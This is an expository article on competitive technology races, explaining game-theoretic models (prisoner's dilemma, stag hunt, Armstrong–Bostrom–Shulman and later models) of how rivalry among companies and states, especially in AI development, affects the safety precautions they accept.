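# Competitive Races and Risk-Taking in Science and Technology

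## What a technology race is and how it can change the risks people accept

A technology race is a contest in which two or more parties try to reach the same technical goal first and gain from being first. The parties may be scientists who want to publish a finding, companies that want a market, or states that want a weapon before another state has it. The prize is what the winner gains over the losers, which may be credit, profit, military advantage, or safety from the rival. Such races often speed up discovery, but a party that believes a rival is close may also accept dangers it would refuse if it had no rival.

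Suppose two teams are developing the same new battery and expect to finish on the same day. The first to sell it takes the whole market, worth 100 points, and the other drops out. A safety test takes a month. An untested battery has a 20% chance of catching fire in use, in which case its maker earns nothing. For simplicity, assume a tested battery never catches fire. A team with no rival would run the test, because the delay wouldn't reduce its earnings, while skipping the test would lower them to 80 points on average. When there is a rival, the delay can determine who sells first. If both teams test, or neither does, each has an even chance of selling first. If only one team skips the test, that team sells first.

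The lost month is an example of the safety-performance trade-off, in which effort or time spent on safety slows a competitor down. Models of races usually assume this trade-off. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race to build powerful AI mathematically, and developers in it who follow safety procedures bear a cost that the others avoid and also move more slowly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers then at OpenAI, lists where such costs come from. Companies pay for testing and for research into side effects, forgo some lucrative products, and accept limits on performance, such as a lower top speed for a self-driving car. Whether the trade-off exists in a given case has to be checked with evidence, because a test that catches a defect early can save more time than it takes, which gives even a hurried team a reason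 to run it.

It also matters whether a disaster is private or shared. A private disaster harms only the party whose product fails. In the AI-race game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that develops unsafely moves forward 1.5 steps a round instead of 1, but if a random draw at the end goes against it, it loses everything it earned while its rival loses nothing. A shared disaster harms careful and careless parties alike. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between two states in which each can win safely, lose safely, or suffer a catastrophe that ruins both.

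### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Start with the batteries and a private disaster. Each cell gives the average points for team A, then for team B.

| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **A skips the test** | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

A scores more by skipping, whatever B does. If B tests, A gets 80 by skipping and 50 by testing. If B skips, A gets 40 by skipping and 0 by testing. The same is true for B, so both skip and each gets 40, when each could have had 50 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both teams skipping is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and a game can have more than one. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart,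 so that meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) credits Dawes with reducing such dilemmas to two inequalities: each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

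If the disaster is shared, a burning battery also destroys the district where both teams have their factories, and each team loses 200 points.

| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50, 50 | −40, 40 |
| **A skips the test** | 40, −40 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by matching B's choice, whether B tests (50 against 40) or skips (0 against −40). There are two Nash equilibria, one careful and one reckless, and both teams prefer the careful one. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if they all help to trap the stag but go without if one of them runs off after smaller game. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) applied the story to states that all want to preserve the status quo but have no higher authority to enforce it.

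To work out how much trust the careful outcome needs, Askell and colleagues weight each payoff by the probability *p* that the other side cooperates. A averages 50*p* − 40(1 − *p*) points by testing and 40*p* by skipping the test, so A should test only if it is more than 80% sure that B will. A needs less trust in B when a fire would do more damage. Raising the damage from 200 points to 1,000 lowers the threshold to about 19%.

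However, in the battery case, testing is never the better reply to a rival who skips it, no matter how large the shared damage. The rival will sell an untested battery anyway, so a team that tests gives up its chance of the prize and is still exposed to the damage. If a fire instead harmed only the team that made the battery, and that team lost more than 400 points on top of the lost sales, testing would be best whatever the rival did.

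That limit depends on the month deciding the race for certain. Roussel and colleagues let the slower side win sometimes. Their two states either pause or race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and a racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure the researchers base on expert surveys with widely scattered answers. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little randomness in who comes first, their formulas give two thresholds:

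- If each state thinks a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other does not.

When one state is ahead, a fourth pattern can appear, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Much of the dispute about AI races is over which payoff table describes them. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and holding back alone 0. They then argue that racing is more dangerous and winning less valuable than advocates suppose, and cut the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for a mutual race to 1. Even with these payoffs, racing ties with restraint if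 the rival holds back and still beats it if the rival races, so a state that looked only at the table would lose nothing by racing. Katzke and Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that building superintelligence carries enough risk of war, loss of control or a coup at home that each state would rather nobody built it, which makes the situation a stag hunt. Both papers use their own estimates of the payoffs, but a government's choice would depend on its officials' estimates.

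### When competition makes products safer

Rivalry does not always lower safety. Drug companies compete hard to be first to market, but they generally do not keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that customers, courts and regulators penalize drug companies for their failures, which raises the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. They do not test this explanation.

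In the battery case, if a court would fine the maker of a burning battery more than 400 points, testing is the best choice whatever the rival does. This holds even if the fire also harms everyone else, because the maker faces a penalty of its own on top of the shared harm. But a company worth 300 points cannot pay a fine of 400, so fines are a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters. Customers are also a weak check if they cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one, and they may not care about harm to strangers, such as pedestrians endangered by a car with faulty brakes.

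*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) found that approval processes were minimal or absent for most uses of AI and that liability law was underdeveloped, so AI was poorly covered by these standards. The pressure to hurry may be weaker than it looks. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants to a market can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and that in some markets this is worth more than being first.

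### Known weapons, new inventions and imagined rivals

The phrase "arms race" covers two different kinds of competition. When two states that already have missiles build more of them, both know that the weapon works, each can try to count the other's stock, and the competition has no set end point. In a race to invent something, nobody may know whether the thing can be built at all, and a rival's progress is hidden in laboratories and in people's heads. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. This makes it easier to misjudge a rival and harder to correct the mistake.

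In what Askell and colleagues call a perpetual R&D race, there is no finish line, and companies try to stay ahead of one another year after year. They are still under pressure to hurry, at least while the gap between them is small. But because they interact repeatedly, they can build trust and punish those who break it, which they can't do in a single race for a decisive invention.

A race also needs at least two competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a party is racing to AGI if its actions are driven mainly by the aim of getting there before others, so by their definition one party can race alone. A clearer name for this is a one-sided sprint, in which a party hurries, and takes the risks of hurrying, because of a rival that is far behind or not competing at all. The example historians know best is the wartime atomic bomb project, which grew out of fear of a German bomb. A sprint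 and a race may feel the same to the party that is hurrying, but an agreement with the rival can end a race, while better information about the rival may be enough to end a sprint.

It is disputed, for example, whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think the story of such a race is largely American, spread in good part by technology companies that stand to gain from it, and they see no public sign that China is trying to get there first. Public conduct is weak evidence about a programme a government would want to hide. There is also some evidence that China is racing. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment, although this is a company's plan, not a state's. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to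 race if the American story takes hold. A false belief in a race can thus turn one country's sprint into a real race.

### From a belief about a rival to a worse outcome

The claim that races make people reckless is really a chain of four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. A party believes that a rival is close to the same goal.
2. Because of that belief, it puts speed ahead of other aims.
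3. Because of the hurry, it accepts a greater risk than it otherwise would.
4. The greater risk leads to a worse outcome.

The chain can break at any point. A laboratory may believe it has a rival and carry on as before. It may hurry by hiring more people while keeping all its tests. It may gamble and be lucky, though the good outcome is little evidence that the gamble was wise. The chain can also occur when everyone understands the danger. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), describes two teams who both understand the hazards and are still tempted to move resources out of safety work. A mistaken belief in a rival can change behaviour just as much as a correct one.

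No single method covers the whole chain. Researchers use formal models to work out, from assumed beliefs and payoffs, how much speed and risk a calculating party would choose and how likely disaster then becomes. These models cannot show that real people calculate this way. Experiments can test this because researchers set the rules and watch how choices change with the state of the race, although participants risk nothing worse than a smaller payment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

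Researchers can use data on scientists' real careers and results to compare crowded problems with those few people work on, and see whether the work on crowded problems was faster or worse. These data seldom record what each scientist believed about the competition. Historical records are the best source for those beliefs. Letters, minutes and intelligence reports can show what people thought a rival was doing, and archives opened later can show whether they were right. But historians cannot rerun a project without the rival, so they have to judge how much of the risk came from the race.

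## Models of a single choice: how much safety competitors give up, and what knowing the rival does

The two battery teams were equally able, knew all about each other, and could only test or skip the test. Real competitors choose how careful to be, differ in ability, and often have to guess how good their rival is. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes all three features in a small model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Several later models extend this one or contradict it on some point, so this section explains it step by step.

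### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's level of safety.

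A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.6 therefore adds 0.4 to its score and accepts a 40% chance of disaster if it wins. µ sets how much capability counts compared with recklessness. If µ is 10, most capability gaps are too large to make up by dropping precautions, while if µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being reckless enough.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who succeeds when *e* = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

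What the teams choose depends on what they know. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Because nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

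- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The winning project succeeds with probability *s* whoever runs it, but success is worth *e* more to the team if it is the team's own. The gain is ε*se*/µ.
- With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = µ/(*en*), capped at 1. For *e* = 1, µ = 1.5 and two teams, safety is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. With five teams, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so its carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster, while a shortcut improves its chances of winning as much as before.

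In the private case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A more capable team can take more precautions and still compete, so safety rises with capability. In equilibrium a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, and the most capable team wins. If *e* = 1, this is *x*/*n*. With µ = 1.5 as well, the better of two teams has an average capability of 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%. The best of five averages 1.25, which gives a safety of 0.25 and a risk of 75%. In general, as long as µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, the risk is 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)).

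In the public case, every team knows every other team's capability, and their choices depend on the gap ∆ between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to set its own safety below *s* − ∆. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − ∆ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it holds back as long as *s* is no more than ∆/*e*. The leader therefore chooses exactly ∆/*e*, the highest safety at which the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking, or full safety if the gap is larger than *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

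With µ = 1.5, the gap between two teams averages 0.5, and the risk is 51.9%. With five teams, the gap between the best two averages 0.25, and the risk is 75.0%. The two-team risk is a little over 50% because a lead beyond 1 doesn't reduce the risk any further. When µ is at least *e*, the full formula for the risk is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*).

The formulas give these risks of disaster at µ = 1.5:

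| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 51.9% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75.0% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58.3% | 54.4% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table supports only part of this conclusion. Most of the added danger comes from teams learning their own capability. Learning the rival's as well adds about two percentage points for two bitter enemies and almost nothing for five such teams, and when enmity is 0.5 it makes the race safer. They note this exception in their discussion but leave it out of the abstract and conclusion.

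Knowing a rival's capability does more harm when capability matters more. At *e* = 1 and µ = 6, two teams run a risk of 3.7% when each knows only its own capability (private information) and 15.7% when each also knows its rival's (public information). With private information, a team takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. With public information, a team takes risks whenever the two are close, even if both are strong.

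The rows with *e* = 1 also assume extreme hostility. If the disaster would kill everybody, a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as its own death. Halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk for two uninformed teams from 25% to zero. The level of enmity therefore matters a good deal in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

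### Adding luck

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Research isn't like this, and a weaker group sometimes stumbles on the answer first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept nearly everything else, with two states racing for a dangerous military technology, but replaced the certain win with a contest function, a rule that turns performance into a probability of winning. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

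e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where the e being raised to a power is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The number *m* is decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A state whose performance is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 5 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

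Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field, when researchers are searching a wide range of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is a small step from an existing one. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because competitors have more reason to give up safety for an advantage when luck is less likely to cancel it. They prove this for no information and private information. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher at the decisive extreme than at the random one. In their simulations of that case, risk rises steeply as *m* increases, then falls slightly once *m* passes 20.

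Decisiveness also determines whether knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer. In the reported simulation, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. The original formulas, which leave out luck, give both cases the same risk of about 49.5% at these values of µ and enmity, so the differences in the simulation come from luck.

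When capabilities become known, the effect on safety depends on how far apart the states are. If the gap is large, the laggard has little to gain from a shortcut and the leader can be careful. If they are nearly tied, both cut safety sharply to get ahead. The harm in that case depends on how much a small cut improves a state's chance of winning. In an exact tie, a state that lowers its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 88% if *m* is 20, to 62% if *m* is 5, and to 52% if *m* is 1. If luck played no part, the smallest cut would guarantee a win.

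A state that knows only its own capability can't tell whether its rival is equally capable. It plans for a typical gap, which is wide enough that a modest amount of luck changes little. So adding luck to the race makes states that know they are tied much more careful, but states with private information only slightly more careful. Luck also lets the weaker and often less careful state win more often, but in the simulations this harm doesn't outweigh the benefit of greater caution.

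The warning about too much information therefore depends on high enmity and on the assumption that the better performer always wins. The only part that holds generally in the two-state model is that states are never in more danger when they know nobody's capability, including their own, than when each knows only its own. This part has little practical use, because a government can hardly choose not to know what its own laboratories can do.

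Emery-Xu and colleagues take the result to mean that openness about capabilities helps early in a race and harms near the end. To apply this, a government would need to know how decisive the race is, and states act on their beliefs about decisiveness, which may be wrong. The researchers warn that hype about fast and certain progress can raise the risk, because states that believe it see more to gain from each shortcut.

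They also offer historical examples, which are weaker support. The American government gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the race was close, and then it hurried. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals, who didn't know how far it had got, did not start a race. Both cases fit the model, but a failed satellite launch threatens hardly anyone, so the reaction to Sputnik is evidence of haste but not of accepting a shared danger. The researchers also didn't select cases in a way that could have produced evidence against the model.

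In the model so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, the loser also tests dangerous prototypes, and its care counts for some share of overall safety. This makes both states less careful, because each now gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. In the uninformed race with two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1.5 and no luck, the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5% if the winner's and loser's care count equally.

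Knowing what a rival can do does not enable a laboratory to do the same, but sharing findings can. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models AI laboratories that would publish every finding immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan adds that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it reaches foreign rivals. When competitors can react to each other over time, hidden capabilities also make a slow pace harder to sustain, according to the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

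### When a laggard gambles, and when safer technology backfires

A competitor in these models chooses a level of safety once and the race then ends, so it can't wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by contrast, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe let two states delay using a risky technology until they understand it better. A state that waits may learn to use the technology safely, but its rival may use it first.

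If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it skimps on safety and risks using the technology while still behind. An example with invented figures shows why both conditions matter. Winning is worth 0 points and a disaster −100. A laggard that waits loses 90% of the time. If it uses what it has now, it wins 40% of the time, loses 40% and causes a disaster 20%.

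- If losing costs 30 points, waiting costs the laggard 27 on average and gambling costs 32, so it waits.
- If losing costs 60 points, waiting costs 54 and gambling 44, so it gambles.
- A weaker laggard, whose gamble wins only 10% of the time and loses 70%, would pay 62 by gambling. It waits even when losing costs 60.

A laggard that would have gambled becomes less dangerous if it catches up, because it can then compete with a technology it understands better. A close race between bitter rivals can therefore be safer than one in which a rival lags behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the opposite for rivals who know they are level. The results differ because states in their model cannot gain safety without losing performance, while in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a state that learns more can get the same performance at less risk. Judging which result applies to a real race would require knowing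 whether the laggard lacks understanding or only speed.

In the same model, safety research on the riskiest technologies may do less good than expected, or even increase the danger, if nobody is using those technologies yet. Economists call this risk compensation because people offset some of the benefit of a safety measure by taking more risks.

Suppose again that a state loses 30 points if its rival wins, and that it can choose between two versions of a weapon. The cautious version causes a disaster 5% of the time and otherwise wins half the time. The powerful version causes a disaster 20% of the time and otherwise wins 90% of the time. The state loses 19.25 points on average with the cautious version and 22.4 with the powerful one, so it picks the cautious one. Engineers then reduce the powerful version's risk of disaster from 20% to 15%. The average loss with that version drops to 17.55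 points, so the state switches to it, and the risk of disaster for everyone triples from 5% to 15%.

A bigger improvement would have helped, because everyone gains from the switch once the powerful version's risk falls below 5%. The improvement from 20% to 15% would also have helped between worse enemies. If losing the race meant losing 60 points, the state would already have been using the powerful version, and the improvement would have lowered its risk. Safety research on the most dangerous systems is therefore more likely to reduce risk directly in a bitter race. In a milder one, it may matter more to make the cautious version good enough that states keep using it.

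### Copying the successful

Competitors may copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* uses evolutionary game theory, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population because others imitate them. In its model, developers compete in pairs. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and conditional developers start out safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. With some probability *p*, a setback wipes out everything an unsafe developer has earned.

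If the race is short and the final prize dwarfs everything earned along the way, the results depend on just two numbers, *p* and the speed advantage *v* of unsafe developers. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, write out the payoffs. Take the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs as the unit. For *v* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.6, a developer earns roughly this much per round:

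| | Opponent is safe | Opponent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the battery teams. More generally, an unsafe developer earns *v*(1 − *p*) against a safe one and half that against another unsafe one. Two comparisons give the paper's thresholds.

Developers all earn more when everybody is safe than when everybody is unsafe if 0.5 is more than *v*(1 − *p*)/2, which means *p* must be above 1 − 1/*v*. For *v* = 1.5 this is 33%. But imitation favours safe developers only if they earn more than unsafe ones when safe and unsafe opponents are equally common. This requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78% for the same *v*. Between 33% and 78%, which the paper calls the dilemma zone, developers drift into unsafe work although they would all earn more if everybody were safe. Above 78%, fear of a setback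 keeps them safe without any rule. Below 33%, they all earn more if everybody is unsafe, so a safety rule would lower their earnings.

When the risk is between 67% and 78%, the game becomes a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Imitation still moves most populations towards unsafe work, because a safe developer who meets an unsafe one gets nothing. So competitors who copy each other may not end up working safely, even if they would be content to do so together.

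The paper recommends regulating only in the dilemma zone and calls the region below 33% the innovation zone. That advice is less secure than the thresholds, because the paper measures welfare as the developers' average earnings. The results hold up when a setback also hits the other competitors, but the model leaves out harm to the public. If a third of hurried AI projects ended in accidents that hurt bystanders, few people would want those projects left unregulated.

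The pattern changes if the prize is so far away that developers care mainly about what they earn each round. Safe and conditional developers then do well over a wider range of risks. For some low risks they are even more careful than is good for their own earnings, so the paper suggests encouraging them to take more risks. Conditional developers do best where unsafe work is rarely found out, because they respond to it by working unsafely themselves, while developers who are always safe do better where detection is likely. The advice to a regulator can therefore reverse depending on how long the race is, and expert forecasts of when a powerful technology will arrive tend to differ widely.

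Who competes with whom also matters. In the basic model, any developer may meet any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed developers in networks instead. A regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. In networks where a few developers have very many links and most have few, unsafe work became rarer under nearly all conditions. The team infers that a regulator could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected firms. All of this comes from simulation, but researchers have since had people play a version of the safe/unsafe game, for example in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

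### Dividing an industry among more firms

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams to a race always makes it more dangerous if teams know no one's capability, including their own, or if they know everyone's. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 6, their formulas give a risk of 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five is seldom weak. If everyone's capability were public, going from two teams to five would raise the risk from 8.1% to 18.7%.

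Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

They also identify a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain how company leaders can warn about a technology while building it, although sincere optimism or a wish to attract attention would look much the same from outside.

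The effect of giving firms more resources also depends on whether the industry has more or fewer firms than that number. Extra computing power for each firm always brings AGI sooner. It raises the risk of doom in a crowded industry but may lower it in an industry with few firms, because they spend some of the extra power on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore raise the risk if there are only two or three competitors.

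A year earlier, one of the three had reached a very different result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In this model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict a powerful technology. Looser restrictions give a developer a competitive advantage, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone is destroyed. A single developer would be careful, and the danger is greatest with two. Each competitor after the second makes the race safer, as long as no developer values winning more than it fears a catastrophe.

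Polborn's formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost. In a moderately decisive contest (α = 3), the probability of catastrophe is 6.7% with two developers and 2.6% with ten. In a very decisive one (α = 30), it is 42% with two and 21% with ten, even though each developer would give up the prize to avoid a chance of catastrophe above 10%.

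Polborn disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues because their models differ on when a team's carelessness does harm. In the older model, by Armstrong and colleagues, carelessness matters only if the team wins. Each team wins less often when there are more of them, so the expected harm to a team from taking a shortcut falls as the field grows. In Polborn's model, a reckless developer can destroy itself and everyone else whether or not it wins, so the expected harm stays almost the same. The benefit falls instead, because a small shortcut is less likely to put a team ahead of nine rivals than ahead of one.

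Polborn's result also depends on everyone facing the same threshold. Ten developers who all stop at the same point are then no more dangerous than one. If instead each ran its own separate risk of an accident, and all kept to the levels of caution that Polborn calculates for α = 3, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 13% with two developers and 23% with ten. These figures show how easily the ranking can reverse, but they aren't predictions, because developers facing separate risks would choose different levels of caution. A single threshold suits a danger that lies in the laws of nature, such as a chain reaction nobody has understood, while separate risks better fit leaks and accidents, which depend on how each laboratory works.

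Gan counted the danger from AI laboratories both ways. If the total danger from a given amount of research is the same however many laboratories share it, extra laboratories make each one race harder. If every laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, laboratories may slow down as others join, but the combined risk still rises in the cases Gan works out. For AI, then, two of the three economic models imply that fewer competitors are better. None of them covers what a monopoly might do with the technology afterwards.

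The models also differ on whether a single careful firm can make the race safer. In Polborn's model it cannot, because catastrophe depends on the least careful developer. A developer that is more careful than the rest only lowers its own chance of winning, so all of them end up at the level of care set by the one that most wants to win. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, because they have less to fear from it.

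### How much rests on the assumptions

Competitors in these models know how much danger each shortcut adds and how much they would mind losing. Even those who can't see a rival's capability know the range it comes from. Nobody in a real race to invent something has such figures, and errors can be dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and public information, and the leader is 0.9 ahead. It can choose a safety of 0.9, with a 10% risk of disaster. If it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.2, the same rule gives a safety of 0.2 and a risk of 80%. Moving from private to public information never changed the risk that much in the examples above. A false belief about a rival may therefore be more dangerous than either ignorance or knowledge. The comparison of information cases leaves out this danger because the competitors' beliefs in it are always accurate, even when they are uncertain.

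Most of the models also assume the safety-performance trade-off, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as plausible for AI companies. But firms can also compete on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the firms that build products on its AI. Competition leads those firms to invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profits. It also reduces the profits that pay for the investment, so more competition can either raise or lower safety investment overall.

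*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies release AI too early when the first mover has an advantage, and that they are more likely to do so the more similar their technologies are. Without that advantage, a company may wait for its rivals to find the problems, so too few companies enter the market.

How much safety a race threatens depends on how much performance each precaution takes away. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every point of safety lowers performance by one point, from the first precaution to the last. In practice some precautions take almost no time, and a competitor would adopt those whatever its rival did, so the race threatens only the slow and expensive ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume a linear trade-off, but they list it among the limits of their model and cite earlier work in which states choose more safety when the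 first precautions reduce performance less than later ones.

The assumption that competitors are rational is less of a weakness than it may look. Armstrong and colleagues point out that teams could reach the equilibrium without calculating it, if each reduced its precautions a little in response to the others. Developers who merely copy success fall into a similar trap. A bigger problem is that a game can have several equilibria. In Polborn's model, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible, because a lone careful developer can't prevent the catastrophe. The percentages above assume that developers settle on the safest equilibrium available. Polborn supports this assumption by arguing that developers who chose one after another would reach that equilibrium, but the model doesn't guarantee it when they choose simultaneously.

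## Models of races over time: when competitors keep racing and when they hold back

In most of the models so far, competitors decide once how careful to be, and then the race is over. Real races can last for years, during which competitors watch each other and speed up, slow down or drop out. Economists first studied races of this kind by modelling firms that compete for a patent.

In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm decides at the start how much to spend on research. The timing of a discovery is random, but a firm that spends more makes it sooner on average. When more firms enter, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but the first discovery still comes earlier. In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 model, firms instead pay for research month by month until one of them wins, and each firm spends more when it has more rivals.

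Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues (1983), and Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985 and 1987), then built models in which firms can see and respond to each other's progress. Suppose a patent is worth 100 points and research costs 8 points a month. Firm A needs ten more months and firm B eleven. If nothing unexpected happens, B will spend 80 points and come second, so it does better to give up now. A one-month lead is therefore enough to make B quit, and A can then carry on at whatever pace is cheapest. If research depends partly on luck, B may stay in the race because a discovery could put it in front, but it will still give up if A's lead is large enough.

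Firms work faster in a close race because extra effort then has the most effect on who wins. If two firms are level, each with a 50% chance of winning, extra effort that raises one firm's chance to 60% gains it 10 percentage points. A leader that already has a 95% chance of winning can gain at most 5.

None of these models includes the possibility of a disaster. At worst, the firms waste money on duplicate research, and a firm that drops out has nothing more to lose. If the technology could ruin everyone, a firm that drops out can still be harmed by what the leader does next, and the leader has its own reason to stop before the finish. A model of such a race has to cover how far the competitors go before they stop, as well as who wins.

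### How far rivals go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance a technology at the same fixed speed. Each can stop at any time but cannot start again. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and its chance per unit of time, called the hazard, rises as the leading firm gets further. The danger comes only from advancing, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built without further risk of disaster.

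A firm gains by continuing as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard. That growth comes partly from having a better product and partly from taking business from the rival. In one of the economists' examples, a better product adds 0.3 to the growth rate and taking business from an equally advanced rival adds 0.5, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, having run a 22% risk of disaster. If each can take business from the other, they stop when it reaches 0.8, having run a 78% risk. Because they stop at the same point, neither has gained any business by going further.

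But the firms do stop, because each can see what the other does. Once the hazard has reached 0.8, a firm whose rival has stopped would gain too little from going further to justify the danger. So a firm that stops at that point can expect its rival to stop at once.

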